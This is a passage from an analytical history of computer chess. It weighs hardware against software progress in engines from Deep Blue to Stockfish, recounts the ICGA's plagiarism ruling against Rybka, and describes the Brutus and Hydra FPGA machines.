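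The date before 1989 is too precise for the evidence. Stockfish had far more memory in the test than a 386 PC, and hippke warned that his speeds for processors before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few. The ratings are uncertain too. He started from a rating of 3302 on a list by CCRL, a group that tests programs on standard hardware, and subtracted the points that Stockfish lost in matches each time he halved its search. The row used here is seven halvings below that starting point. Most of the matches probably had only 100 games, so the errors could add up to as much as 170 points, though frequent draws between strong versions would reduce that.

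A newer experiment supports the claim that a very slow computer is enough. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) describes tests by a user called EvilNalu, who ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a tiny computer about as fast as a cheap phone from 2010. Stockfish searched only 2,200 positions per second but easily beat the version of Fritz that had drawn with Kramnik in 2002, which was searching 3.5 million per second.

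EvilNalu then slowed the small computer and cut its thinking time until the games became close. Its opponent was Stockfish 1.0, which he rated at 2850 because it had scored slightly better than that Fritz in 100 fast games. Stockfish 1.0 searched 1.8 million positions per second and had 90 minutes for the game, plus an extra minute per move.

| Simulated speed of Stockfish 17.1 | Won, drawn, lost | Estimated rating |
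|---|---|---|
| 50 positions per second | 22, 28, 50 | 2750 |
| 100 positions per second | 43, 33, 24 | 2900 |

At the faster setting, Stockfish 17.1 can search about 16,000 positions per move in a 60-move game, compared with 270 million for Stockfish 1.0. Stockfish 17.1 scored better with about one seventeen-thousandth as many positions. Deep Blue searched 1.4 million times as many positions as Stockfish 17.1.

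Counting positions understates the computing that the newer program used, because it evaluates each position with a neural network. On EvilNalu's computers, Stockfish 17.1 searched about 35 percent as many positions per second as Stockfish 6. If Stockfish 1.0 did about as much work per position as Stockfish 6, the reduction in computing was closer to a factor of 6,000. The human scale is the least certain part, because it rests on one eight-game match between Fritz and Kramnik.

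### Old programs at modern speeds

The opposite test is harder because the old program may lose every game. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke tested Rebel 6, a version of a commercial program that had won a world championship in 1992. It played a then-current Stockfish overnight and lost all 1,000 games.

Rebel's score of zero gives only a minimum for how much stronger Stockfish was, and it can't show how much more computing Rebel would have needed. If Rebel could draw more than about three games in every 1,000 on average, it would probably have drawn at least one in this match. That puts it at least 1,130 points behind by the Elo formula, although nobody has tested the formula properly at such large gaps. Rebel also had to work through an adaptor that took up some of its time. To get a useful result, hippke would have had to slow Stockfish down, but he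 had already done that test.

Other old programs have also lost despite large time advantages. *The future of computer chess* (Zhukov and syzygy, 2025) discusses a match in which Fruit 2.1, a leading program of 2005, lost heavily to a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network, despite having 1,000 times as much thinking time. Both ran on one core of a 2020 processor. *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1* (2025) reports a game in which Stockfish 1.9.1 had two hours and Stockfish 17.1 had one minute, and the older version still lost. One game proves little, but CCRL rates the newer version nearly 500 points higher.

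In 2014, Silver tested a claim by two strong players that chess programs had improved in the previous decade only because computers were faster. He ran Komodo 8 on a phone against Deep Shredder 10, a program from 2006, on a desktop computer that was about 50 times as fast. Komodo won four games and drew two. If all progress had come from hardware, Shredder should have won easily. Silver measured the factor of 50 by running Komodo on both machines, so Shredder's actual speed advantage may have been different. Readers also objected that a 2006 program might not make full use of a 2014 processor.

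### Thirty-two times the computing

To get a number, hippke compared two versions of Stockfish that were closer in strength. Stockfish 3 (2013) needed 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13 (2021) to play equally well. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. When he gave Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing, it gained 189 points.

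He compared this gain with two estimates of the gap between the versions. The gap was 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which play new versions against old ones. The 189-point gain is 50 percent of the first figure and 30 percent of the second, so he credited hardware with 30 to 50 percent of the progress and software with the rest.

That division gives hardware too much. CCRL and the Stockfish team compare versions on equal hardware, so their gaps already consist entirely of software progress. The gain from faster processors comes on top:

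189 / (379 + 189) ≈ 33 percent, and 189 / (631 + 189) ≈ 23 percent.

The computing multiples, which don't depend on ratings, give a similar result. The factor of 8 from hardware is three doublings and the factor of 32 from software is five, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or about 38 percent. Between 2013 and 2021, faster processors probably accounted for a quarter to two fifths of the progress. All of hippke's test games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the proportions might change in longer ones.

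Software progress continued after 2021. The Stockfish team says users who upgrade from version 14 to version 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast at about the same quality. This is the developers' own figure, but a sixfold speedup in about three years is close to the pace hippke measured.

### The years when PCs caught up

The comparison between Stockfish versions begins 16 years after Deep Blue's win. For the earlier period, the best evidence is a rating that one programmer cited in a 2008 forum thread, *Hardware vs Software*. SSDF rated the first version of Rybka, from late 2005, at 2775 on an old 450 MHz AMD processor. Chess Tiger, the leader at the end of 1999, had a rating of 2594 on the same kind of processor.

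Better software alone had therefore added about 181 points in six years. Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902 in 2006 on a 1,200 MHz processor, 308 points above Chess Tiger. Better software accounts for at least 59 percent of that rise, and more if Rybka improved between the two versions. However, as Sonas warned, games between programs may exaggerate such gains.

The participants in the thread disagreed strongly about how much hardware and software had each contributed. Hyatt attributed most of the progress since the mid-1990s to hardware. The programmer Uri Blass cited two SSDF matches as evidence against this. Rybka 3, on a single 1.2 GHz processor, had drawn 20–20 with Zappa Mexico II and beaten Deep Shredder 11 by 20–19, although both opponents ran on four cores at 2.4 GHz, which made their computers up to eight times as fast. Since these two programs were also stronger than the leading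 program of 2005, Blass concluded that three years of software progress were worth more than a tenfold gain in speed. Hyatt dismissed comparisons between different programs as amateurish and challenged the others to name important new techniques besides null-move pruning and late move reductions.

Hyatt and Blass disagreed partly because Hyatt counted published techniques, while Blass counted everything that made a program stronger, including better evaluation and tuning. Another participant pointed out that hardware could easily have contributed more than the published techniques but less than all software improvements combined. Blass's broader definition is the right one for explaining how PCs caught up with Deep Blue, because a better-tuned weight helps a program win just as a new search method does.

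Don Dailey, who had co-written Socrates, agreed with Hyatt. He bet that even someone who took modern knowledge back in time could not write a program for the old machines with an improvement equal to more than a couple of years of hardware progress. The tests of Stockfish at low speeds have since clearly contradicted him, at least for PCs with enough memory to run it.

A rating list can easily mix the effects of better programs and faster processors, as SSDF's did late in 2008. Its top rating jumped just as Rybka 3 took the lead and SSDF introduced new test computers with twice the processor speed, four cores instead of one, and a 64-bit operating system. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* equates the jump to four years of ordinary progress.

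Katja Grace found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that the average program on the SSDF rating list gained 120 points when the list's hardware changed. Two other lists, which did not change hardware at the time, also showed a large jump for Rybka, but SSDF's was roughly 120 points larger. The new computers therefore seem to account for about 120 points of Rybka's jump on the SSDF list, and its new version for the rest.

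Grace found fairly smooth progress of about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. Earlier writers had tried to attribute the whole rise between 1978 and 1989 to the extra plies that faster hardware allowed, at 200 points each. Grace thought this implausible because it left almost no room for better software in those 11 years. On equal hardware, versions of Rybka gained about 200 points after 2006, nearly all of it in one jump. Software progress could therefore be large, and the smooth overall rise does not show that steadily improving processors accounted for most of it.

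Hardware seems to account for much more of the improvement in a later statistical study. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. (Neil Thompson is not the Ken Thompson who built Belle.) They found that a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, and that differences in computing explained 88 percent of the variation in playing strength.

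The 88 percent figure doesn't measure how much of the progress hardware caused, because computing power and software both improved in almost every year of the study. If a program from 1990 has ten times the computing power of one from 1980 and also ten years of better methods, comparing computing power with strength credits hardware with both gains. The study cites hippke's finding that modern software would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC, which would be impossible if software mattered as little as the remaining 12 percent suggests. The gain from hardware also varies widely around the average of 242 points. In hippke's table, ten times the computing power adds about 840 points to a very weak Stockfish and about 73 to a very strong one.

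### Which way do the errors run?

Programmers tune their programs for the hardware of their day, so a program looks worse when tested on hardware from another era. Stockfish's developers mostly test it in short games at a few million positions per move, and hippke thought nobody tried to improve it at far lower counts. A team that set out to write the best program for a 386 would probably do better than an unmodified Stockfish 8, so the old-hardware tests understate what modern knowledge could achieve on those machines.

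Old programs have the same trouble on new computers. Most programs written before about 1996 could use only one processor, and their programmers could not adjust them for searches 1,000 times as large. Part of Fruit's defeat may therefore come from settings that a programmer could now correct. In an exchange with Matovic (2025) in *The future of computer chess*, another participant suggested taking the best program of an earlier period and tuning all its parameters on modern computers. He was sure the tuned program would beat every rival of its time on the original hardware, which would count as software progress even though such tuning was not practical then.

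Games between versions of the same program usually exaggerate the difference between them. For Stockfish 3 and 13, the team's own tests gave a gap 1.66 times as large as CCRL's. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts gaps between Stockfish versions into computing with the formula

computing factor = e^(gap / 143).

A gap of 631 rating points corresponds to a factor of 82, and a gap of 379 points to a factor of 14. hippke directly measured a factor of 32, between the two, so an estimate based only on the team's ratings would have been more than twice the measured factor.

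In his test of Stockfish 8, hippke measured how much the program lost against itself when he reduced its search. The same exaggeration would make the software look weaker than it is. If those losses were also 1.66 times too large, Stockfish would still have been at Kasparov's level with about 23,000 positions per move, instead of the 83,000 that his table implies. This correction is speculative, because slowing a program down may not have the same effect as changing its version.

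A more serious objection is that later hardware helped to create the later software. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that programs had gained from more computing than anyone could have afforded in the old program's time. Opening books and endgame tables are easy to remove, and hippke's tests used neither. He put the value of the largest endgame tables at only about 50 points. But a program's weights and search settings come from enormous numbers of test games, and removing them would mean removing most of the program.

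In another part of the thread about Fruit (Blass, Czub and Kominek, 2025), John Kominek argued that nobody can fully separate the effects of faster processors and better programs, because computing power helps programmers find better software, which then runs well on small machines. He noted that Stockfish's developers use what amounts to a supercomputer to build a program for laptops and phones. In the 2008 thread, michiguel had already answered "Neither!" to the question of hardware or software.

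The role of memory is easier to test. Christopher Whittington, a veteran chess programmer, objected in Zhukov and syzygy's thread that much of Stockfish's progress needed large amounts of memory, and he guessed that little would be left without it. His point is strongest for neural networks. By EvilNalu's estimate, a 286 might be fast enough to play at Kasparov's level with Stockfish 17.1, but it has nowhere near enough memory to hold the network. However, another programmer in the thread had squeezed a neural network into 320 kilobytes. A program called ice4 takes up only 4,096 bytes and has a CCRL rating of 3151, which shows that a strong program can be small. It may use much more memory while it runs, though, so it doesn't fully answer Whittington.

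No one has tried the hardest version of the test, which Thorsten Czub, another participant, proposed running on the Mephisto Nigel Short. This 1993 chess computer has a 5 MHz processor, 64 kilobytes for the program and 8 kilobytes of working memory, and SSDF rates it 1950. Blass guessed that modern knowledge would add at least 200 points to that rating, but said somebody would have to pay a programmer to find out.

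Changes in processors also helped only the programs that could use them. Regan gives the example of the 64-bit processor, which can hold one yes-or-no fact about every square of the board in a single number. Suppose a rook stands on square 1 of a row whose squares run from 0 to 7. The squares to its right are 2 to 7, which the program writes as 11111100, counting from the right. If one of its own pieces stands on square 5, the program subtracts one from that square's value:

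00100000 − 1 = 00011111.

It then keeps only the squares marked in both numbers. These are squares 2, 3 and 4, the ones the rook can reach. This takes two steps instead of a loop over the squares. Regan thought such methods had reduced the advantage of special chess circuits. The gain needed both a wider processor and a program written to use it, so it can't fairly be credited to either one alone.

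### Were special chips necessary in 1997?

With later software, a typical 1997 PC would have been fast enough to play above Kasparov's level. By hippke's speed figures, it would have run Stockfish 8 at about 28,000 positions per second, or 5 million positions in three minutes. His table gives a rating of about 3270 for that many positions, and about 3090 for a tenth as many. The errors in the test would have to be very large to bring the program below Kasparov's level.

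Nobody had that software in 1997, and money alone could not have bought it, because programmers still had to think of the improvements, which took the whole field about two decades. Money could have sped up only the testing. Much of the progress came from small improvements, and one PC would have taken about 39 days to play the 18,500 three-minute games needed to confirm a gain of five points. The $5 million that Deep Blue reportedly cost would have bought about 1,600 PCs at $3,000 each, enough to play those games in 35 minutes.

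More realistically, IBM could have run a commercial program on its supercomputer's 30 general-purpose processors, without the chess chips. If dividing the search among them had made the program ten times as fast, it would have searched about 2.1 plies deeper at a branching factor of 3. That extra depth is worth 260 points at Heinz's rate and 420 at Thompson's, about the same as Deep Blue's probable lead of 300 to 400 points over PC programs.

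So the chips may not have been necessary even with the software of 1997, but they were the safer choice. Few commercial programs of the time could use more than one processor, and Star Socrates, which was written for parallel computers, had only tied in 1995 with Fritz running on a single Pentium. Hsu's team had been building chess circuits for over ten years and knew much better what to expect from them.

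## Did PC programs use the custom machines' ideas?

PC programs matched the custom machines' strength mostly by using different methods, not by copying them. Much of their search depth came from null-move pruning and, after 2005, from late move reductions, neither of which Deep Blue used to shorten its search. PC programmers took some ideas from the custom machines, but these seem to have arrived late or added little strength.

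Two programs can also resemble each other because both authors drew on an older source. Campbell and colleagues acknowledged that Deep Blue's quiescence search and transposition tables came from earlier programs. For extensions of a fraction of a ply, they cited a 1989 article co-written by David Levy. A PC program could therefore have any of these features without copying Deep Blue.

| Idea | Published by | Use in PC programs |
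|---|---|---|
| Singular extensions | Deep Thought's builders, 1988 | Apparently in Rybka 3 (2008), then in Stockfish 1.6 (2009) |
| Endgame databases | Thompson, 1986 (article) and 1991 (CD-ROMs) | Fritz, Shredder and Chess Genius, in the 1990s |
| Deep Blue's evaluation features | IBM's team, 1999 and 2002 | No clear case |
| Null-move pruning | Beal, 1989; Goetsch and Campbell, 1990; Donninger, 1993 | Common from the early 1990s |

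### Singular extensions

Deep Thought used singular extensions, which search more deeply where one move is much better than the rest, and the method was public while the machine was still playing. The clearest evidence that PC programs used it comes from two decades later, in a forum post quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki. The post is about Stockfish 1.6, whose main change was an improved form of the method. Its writer traced the improvement to a clone of Rybka, and so to Rybka itself.

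The clone was probably Ippolit, which programmers published under false names in 2009. According to Riis (2012), *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part two)*, Rajlich called it a disassembled Rybka 3 with changes. If so, the idea went from a custom machine into a commercial PC program, and then through disassembly into a free one.

The earliest PC use of singular extensions traced here is in Rybka 3, two years after an earlier Rybka had passed the highest human rating, though other PC programs may have used them sooner. The computation they require may explain some of the delay. Deep Blue gave up about two plies of full-width search to use its extensions, and a PC program that examined a small fraction as many positions had less depth to spare.

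### Thompson's endgame databases

Thompson began building endgame databases with Belle in the 1970s. His program started from positions whose result was already known and worked backwards until it had the result of every position with the same pieces. The databases soon showed errors in human theory. Regan's example is queen against rook, where players believed the rook had to stay close to its king. Belle's database showed that the rook could often run away and survive for up to 31 moves. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen against Belle's rook and failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on the 50th move.

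By the mid-1980s Thompson had finished the endings with five pieces, counting kings and pawns. If there are no pawns, symmetry leaves only 462 ways to place the two kings, so each ending has at most

462 × 64³ ≈ 121 million positions.

In 1991 Thompson began to issue his endgame databases on four CD-ROMs. Chessprogramming wiki's *Thompson's Databases* lists Fritz, Shredder and Chess Genius among the programs that used them, but does not give the date each program began doing so.

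Thompson's endgame databases are the most direct transfer from a custom machine to PC programs, but they probably made little difference to the programs' strength. Reading the discs was slow, and the data showed only whether the weaker side lost. According to ChessBase's *Thompson databases*, a program consulted them only when the position was on the board. It could not look ahead from a middlegame and check whether an exchange would lead to a won ending. Eugene Nalimov's later databases made such lookups practical during a search. Haworth recalled in 2003 that programs at the world championship switched to them within a year of their appearing on Hyatt's server.

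Deep Blue's builders took much of their endgame data from Thompson's CD-ROMs, which PC owners could also buy. The builders said the endgame data played no critical part in the matches with Kasparov.

### What the Deep Blue papers offered

The main papers on Deep Blue came out too late to explain most of how PC programs caught up. Hsu described the chips in 1999, and the fuller article by Campbell and his colleagues appeared in a journal in 2002. By then Deep Junior had matched Deep Blue on Regan's measure of move quality, and Deep Fritz drew with Kramnik later that year.

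PC programmers could still learn from the 2002 article, which describes all the groups of evaluation features. One penalised "wasted" pawns, which cannot produce a passed pawn even though they outnumber the enemy pawns facing them. Another could reward pieces that work well together, such as a queen and knight. The article does not give most of the values, so a PC programmer would have had to find new ones, and each added feature would have slowed the program.

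Deep Blue gave bonuses to opening moves that strong players had often chosen. Copying these bonuses would slow a PC program less, because a program needs to work them out only for the current position on the board, which takes almost no search time.

Borrowing from Deep Blue's evaluation is hard to prove because much of it was already widely known. Deep Blue and many PC programs penalised doubled and isolated pawns, but Shannon had suggested both penalties in 1950. Finding a rarer feature in a PC program, such as Deep Blue's half credit for a rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, would be better evidence.

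### A method that Deep Blue's builders had studied

The history of null-move pruning is the best evidence that PC programs took a different route from the custom machines. Don Beal had devised a quiescence search with null moves by 1986 and published more experiments in 1989. Goetsch and Campbell published *Experiments with the null-move heuristic* in 1990. In 1993 Chrilly Donninger proposed varying R, the number of plies by which a program shortens its search after a null move, or pass. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, who trace the method through these papers, reported in 2002 that programs with this kind of pruning had won every world championship since 1992.

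The Campbell named on the 1990 paper is Murray Campbell, who helped build both Deep Thought and Deep Blue. The paper appeared in the same book as a chapter on Deep Thought that he co-wrote. When he and his colleagues later explained why Deep Blue's hardware did not use null-move pruning, they cited the 1990 paper and Beal's as early research that had not given them enough evidence.

Early tests may have made the method look weaker than it was. Most programs then used R = 1, the safest setting, which saves far less work than R = 2. Deep Blue's chips also had little depth to cut, since they usually searched only the last four or five plies. With four plies left and R = 2, just one ply remains after a pass, so the search can easily miss a threat.

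But the fixed circuits can't be the whole explanation, because software ran the first eight plies of a typical search and the team could change it. That software already tried passes to detect threats, so the team could have used the results for pruning without making a new chip. They chose the safety of a full-width search instead. PC programs were much slower, so their programmers had a stronger reason to accept the risk of pruning.

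PC programmers also benefited from Campbell's work on null moves. He and Goetsch had hinted that a program could check the result of a pass with a shallower search of the real moves. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu developed this idea into verified null-move pruning 12 years later.

### Journals, tournaments and open source

Custom machine builders and PC programmers read the same publications. The journal of the International Computer Chess Association (ICCA) published the 1988 paper on singular extensions, Thompson's endgame research and, after it was renamed, work on verified null-move pruning.

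They also met at tournaments. In *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint*, a 2015 forum thread, Hyatt remembered the annual ACM championships as a place to exchange ideas and make friends. He said he had talked regularly with Hsu and Campbell and had known before the 1989 world championship that they were adding processors. The ACM held its last championship in 1994, and much of the discussion moved to internet forums.

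By then Hyatt was turning from Cray Blitz to Crafty, a program for ordinary computers, and he let anyone read its source code. Programmers could study how the parts of a strong program fitted together, including details that journal articles usually left out. Through Crafty, the experience of a supercomputer team reached PC programmers more directly than anything from the custom machines except Thompson's databases.

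Fruit had a larger effect. Fabien Letouzey, its author, released the first version in 2004 and the open-source version 2.1 in June 2005. Fruit came second in that year's world championship. Riis thought its strength came less from new ideas than from expressing old ones more cleanly. Letouzey likewise said in 2008 that he could not think of a search feature in Fruit that nobody had described before, and that the same was true of nearly all its evaluation.

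Rajlich said in December 2005 that many programs had made a "massive jump" after the release of Fruit 2.1. According to Riis, the commercial program Hiarcs made its biggest gain in 12 years about six months afterwards. The timing suggests that Hiarcs's author learned from Fruit, but doesn't show what he used.

Ideas also spread from programs whose source code was secret. In 2007 an unknown programmer released Strelka, which played much like Rybka, and published its source code the next January. Ippolit followed in 2009. Houdini was the next leading program, and its programmer openly credited Ippolit and Stockfish with much of its strength. Rajlich thought that the top programs stayed within 50 to 70 rating points of one another because ideas spread so easily between them.

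This exchange helps explain the rapid progress after 2005, but not how Fritz drew its match with Kramnik in 2002 or how Junior drew with Kasparov in 2003, before Fruit existed.

### The case against Rybka

The best-known accusation of copying in computer chess concerned PC programs, not the custom machines. In March 2011 Letouzey and 13 other programmers, including Ban, Dailey and Romstad, complained to the International Computer Games Association (ICGA, formerly the ICCA) that Rybka 1.0 Beta, released in December 2005, was derived from Fruit 2.1. The ICGA required each world championship entry to be its developers' original work. If their code included or was "derived from" other people's game-playing code, they had to name those people on the entry form, and Rajlich had not named Letouzey.

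Van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, in *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, give the ICGA's side of the case. One of them is Levy, who was the ICGA's president. The investigating panel did not have Rybka's source code, so its members had to work from the finished program that users ran. They found three main kinds of evidence:

- Rybka 1.0 Beta and Fruit scored nearly the same features in nearly the same way, including pawns, mobility, rooks and king safety.
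- An earlier, unreleased Rybka contained large blocks of code identical to Crafty's, including obsolete code and tests that no longer served any purpose.
- Rybka's rating had risen from about 2064 to 2919 in little more than a year, while programs past their first year of development had historically gained at most 50 to 100 points a year.

The Crafty evidence is the strongest proof of copying, because a programmer who borrows only ideas has no reason to reproduce someone else's leftover code. But the Rybka version with that code came before the ones that played in the championships. The rating jump is weaker evidence, since Rajlich could have gained many points by legitimately learning from Fruit. The case about the championships therefore depended mainly on the evaluation function.

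Sixteen panel members voted that Rajlich had broken the rule, and none voted against. Ken Thompson was among the members convinced of his guilt. On 28 June 2011 the ICGA's five-member executive unanimously found him guilty of plagiarising Crafty and Fruit. Doggers's *Rybka disqualified and banned from World Computer Chess Championships* published the ruling in full. The ruling disqualified Rybka from the championships of 2006 to 2010, annulled its four titles, required the return of trophies and prize money, and banned Rajlich for life.

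In 2005 Rajlich said he had gone through Fruit's code "forwards and backwards and took many things". But he told Levy in an email, which *FIDE Rules on ICGA* reproduces, that Rybka's source code was original and that he had used only ideas. He said the "Rybka code" in the evidence was "just someone's imagination". He declined to give the panel a fuller defence, although ICGA (2012) lists six times Levy invited him to respond between February and June.

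His objection to the reconstructed code has some merit. Compiling source code usually removes its names and comments, and many different source texts can produce the same instructions. An investigator who writes the instructions out again as source code can therefore make them look more or less like Fruit. Riis accused the panel of doing this in *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)*. But the objection does not explain why the two programs scored so many of the same features in the same way.

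Riis argued that this similarity showed shared algorithms, not copied code, and in *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part three)* he listed ten differences between the two evaluations. He also cited tests in which Rybka 1.0 Beta matched Fruit's moves no more often than unrelated programs did. But a programmer could rewrite Fruit's evaluation, change the weights and use a different search, and the new program might choose quite different moves. The tests are therefore stronger evidence against wholesale copying than against a derived evaluation.

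Strelka is an unreliable guide to what Rybka contained, because its author had probably consulted Fruit directly. Strelka used many of Fruit's names for functions and constants, which he was unlikely to have recovered from the finished Rybka. Letouzey described Strelka as a complete rewrite of Fruit with some new ideas, similar to a translation, and Rajlich had said that Strelka 2.0 was a clone of Rybka 1.0 Beta. Even if both men were right, this doesn't establish that Rybka was also a rewrite of Fruit.

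The main question is whether rewriting another program's evaluation feature by feature counts as original work. The ICGA's rule covered both copied and derived code, which supports the finding that Rajlich should have named Letouzey. Rajlich called the word "derived" vague. Riis pointed out that the notes supplied with Rybka had thanked Fruit, but Levy replied that the rule concerned the entry form.

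The ruling also has weaknesses. Most of the investigation concerned Rybka 1.0 Beta, and the panel examined nothing later than version 2.3.2a. For the later championships, the ICGA relied mainly on the argument that each new Rybka was developed from earlier ones. Two of the three people who ran the investigation had an interest in the outcome. Hyatt had written Crafty, and Harvey Williamson belonged to the Hiarcs team, which the ruling made the 2008 champion. Levy said that a rival's complaint still deserves a hearing. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection to rivals running the investigation. Levy's critics had interests too. Riis moderated the Rybka forum, and ChessBase, which published his articles, sold Rybka.

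The lifetime ban was the hardest part to defend. In 2006 the ICGA had removed another program, LION++ 1.5, from the championship because it was not original work, but had later let its developers enter a different program. They had credited Letouzey in LION++'s comments, though not on the entry form. Rebel13.nl argues that the rules of the time let officials act during a tournament but not undo its results afterwards.

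Rajlich and Chris Whittington, another programmer, took the case to FIDE's ethics commission in 2012. The commission did not overturn the disqualification because it considered the ICGA solely responsible for interpreting its own tournament rules. But it found that the lifetime ban had no clear basis in the ICGA's statutes and that the procedure had not protected Rajlich enough. *The Rybka* (2015) quotes the commission's decision to warn the ICGA and invite it to change its statutes.

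## What happened to later attempts to lead with special hardware?

Hsu planned the first of these attempts. In August 1998 he ended a talk on the Deep Blue chip with a slide titled "World Chess Champion on a PC?", in which he proposed plugging a small array of new chips into an ordinary computer. Fotland, who was in the audience, reported that Hsu was negotiating with IBM for rights to the chip and planned to sell it. By spring 1999 Hsu was forming a start-up to make a chess chip for consumers. He thought a desktop machine with this chip could beat the world champion in a formal match as early as 2000.

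### The consumer chip

IBM had made Deep Blue's chips with a process whose smallest features were about 0.6 microns wide, already old technology in 1997. Hsu calculated that a new design made at 0.35 microns could examine about 30 million positions per second. At 0.18 microns, he expected one chip to hold four chess processors and exceed the sustained speed of the whole 1997 machine.

Most of the speedup Hsu promised depended on the new design. Circuits get faster roughly in proportion as their features shrink, so moving the old design to 0.35 microns would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, while Hsu was promising 12 to 15 times. The new chip would have had 33 nanoseconds for each position, less than one clock cycle of the old chip, which took 40 to 50. Hsu had ruled out a much faster design for the 1997 match because it was too risky in the time available.

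One such chip would have been as fast as 12 to 15 Deep Blue chips, with no losses from dividing the search. The full Deep Blue was only as fast as 38 to 58 of its chips running at full efficiency, so the new chip would have had between a fifth and two fifths of its effective speed. By the usual rule, that would have put the new chip 100 to 175 rating points behind Deep Blue, and three to five of them on a card would have matched it.

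The plan soon fell behind schedule. *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* (Gasch, 1999) describes a talk Hsu gave in October 1999, a week after leaving IBM. He had IBM's permission to build on the Deep Blue chip but had not started work, and he was looking for private backers. He now hoped to play Kasparov in 2001 or 2002 with a single-processor card in a normal PC, and he put his chance of winning at better than 50 percent. He also planned to include null-move pruning that he could switch on and off, though he still believed that a fast enough machine with good extensions would not need it.

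No product followed. *Hsu, Feng-Hsiung 1959-* lists him next at a Hewlett-Packard research laboratory, and by 2005 he was working on mobile devices for Microsoft. In an interview with the Computer History Museum that year, he said a new match had become unlikely because the press no longer found the contest very interesting and because Kasparov and Kramnik had already failed to beat programs on PC-class machines.

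Both reasons would also have hurt the start-up, since a match with Kasparov was the obvious way to advertise the card. Hsu had hoped to play that match by the end of 2002. By then Deep Fritz, running on eight processors, had drawn with Kramnik. Even on a single processor, a commercial program already beat nearly everyone who might buy one. A card that made such a program stronger would have been hard to sell to anyone but enthusiasts.

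Hsu also said he would now use an FPGA to build a chess machine. He had tested Deep Blue's chip in a software simulation that ran between a thousand and a million times slower than the chip itself. An FPGA would be at most 10 to 100 times slower than a custom chip, and a designer could run the real circuit on it and correct mistakes much sooner. Another programmer had been doing this for several years.

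### Brutus

The Austrian programmer Chrilly Donninger began work on Brutus in about 2001. ChessBase paid for the project and hoped to sell a version of it. ChessBase's *What is Brutus?* (2002) describes Brutus as a standard PC with a single FPGA card, on which Donninger could add chess knowledge without slowing the search. Brutus scored 50 percent in its first public tournament, at Paderborn in March 2002.

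Brutus improved quickly. It came third in the world championship that July, with 7 points out of 9, and fourth in the next one, in Graz in late 2003, with 8.5 out of 11. Fourth place was a disappointment, and Donninger's team had to look for a new sponsor.

They found one at the same event. Nasir Ali, a founder of the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, had come to Graz to talk to the leading programmers. In ChessBase's *All about the Hydra chess project* (2004), he called Brutus's win over Fritz a key moment. But the game was a poor test of the hardware because, according to Donninger and Lorenz's *Innovative Opening-Book Handling* (2006), both programs used an opening book by the same author, and Fritz's programmer had changed his copy in a way that gave Brutus the advantage. PAL also ran its own experiments on an eight-processor version before taking over the project and renaming it Hydra.

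PAL already sold computer clusters, and its managers liked chess. Nasir Ali said the company also wanted experience running heavy computations on specialised hardware, which it hoped to apply to matching fingerprints and DNA. PAL's motives were much like IBM's, since a famous chess machine could help sell other computers.

### How Hydra divided the search

Hydra ran on a cluster of linked PC servers in Abu Dhabi, with one FPGA card for each processor. The processors searched the early plies in software and the cards searched the last ones, as in Deep Blue, but Hydra had no permanent master to hand out the work. Donninger and Ulf Lorenz, a researcher at the University of Paderborn, describe the following procedure:

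1. One processor receives the position on the board and starts searching it as if it were alone.
2. Every idle processor asks another one, chosen at random, for work.
3. If the processor it asks has moves it has not yet searched, it gives one of the resulting positions away, together with the scores that each side can already guarantee itself. The helper can give away parts of its own task in turn.
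4. If the first processor later finds a better move, it sends the helper a corrected limit, and the helper starts again. If the position no longer matters, the helper stops.
5. When the remaining search is small enough, a processor passes it to its FPGA card, which holds a complete chess program with its own search and evaluation.

Hydra searched 18 times as fast with 32 processors and cards as with one, an efficiency of 56 percent. Deep Blue's builders had estimated 8 to 12 percent for their full machine. Hydra had far fewer chips to keep busy, which makes high efficiency easier to reach, and it avoided Deep Blue's worst bottleneck, the single master processor.

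Each card ran at 50 MHz and took at most nine cycles per position, so a busy card examined at least

50 million / 9 ≈ 5.6 million positions per second.

Each Hydra card was more than twice as fast as a Deep Blue chip, and it used hardware that anyone could buy and reprogram. Thirty-two busy cards would examine at least 178 million positions a second, close to the 200 million that ChessBase's *adams vs hydra the execution continues* reports. Multiplying one card's speed by 18 gives an effective speed of about 100 million. The same calculation for Deep Blue gives 76 to 145 million, so Hydra roughly matched Deep Blue's effective speed with one fifteenth as many chess chips.

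Hydra also used null-move pruning and typically searched about 18 plies, compared with 12 for Deep Blue. At 178 million positions per second and three minutes a move, that depth implies an effective branching factor of about 3.8, while Deep Blue's was 7.1. Hydra thus combined the speed of a custom machine with much of the pruning that had let PC programs do without that speed.

The team could correct the FPGA's program almost as easily as ordinary software. In the fifth game of a match in August 2004, Hydra outplayed Shredder for 41 moves, then made what Donninger called a terrible move and only drew. He traced the mistake to a special rule for bishops of opposite colours. He had changed the rule by the end of the sixth game, and with the new rule Hydra would have played the right move. Deep Thought 2's builders had only been able to work around a similar fault.

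Speed was of little use if the opening book had already decided the game. Donninger and Lorenz wrote that this happened in most games between top programs, and in one game at Graz Shredder was still following its book when the players agreed a draw. They gave Hydra opening bonuses like Deep Blue's and also adjusted its thinking time. If Hydra's own search preferred a move that appeared in the database, they multiplied the planned time by

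10 / (3√N),

where N is the number of games with that move, with extra weight for games between elite players. If N was 100, Hydra used a third of its normal time. If N was only 4, it thought for about 1.7 times as long.

### Hydra's results

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Paderborn computer tournament | First, 6.5 out of 7 |
| August 2004 | Match with Shredder 8 | Won 5.5–2.5 |
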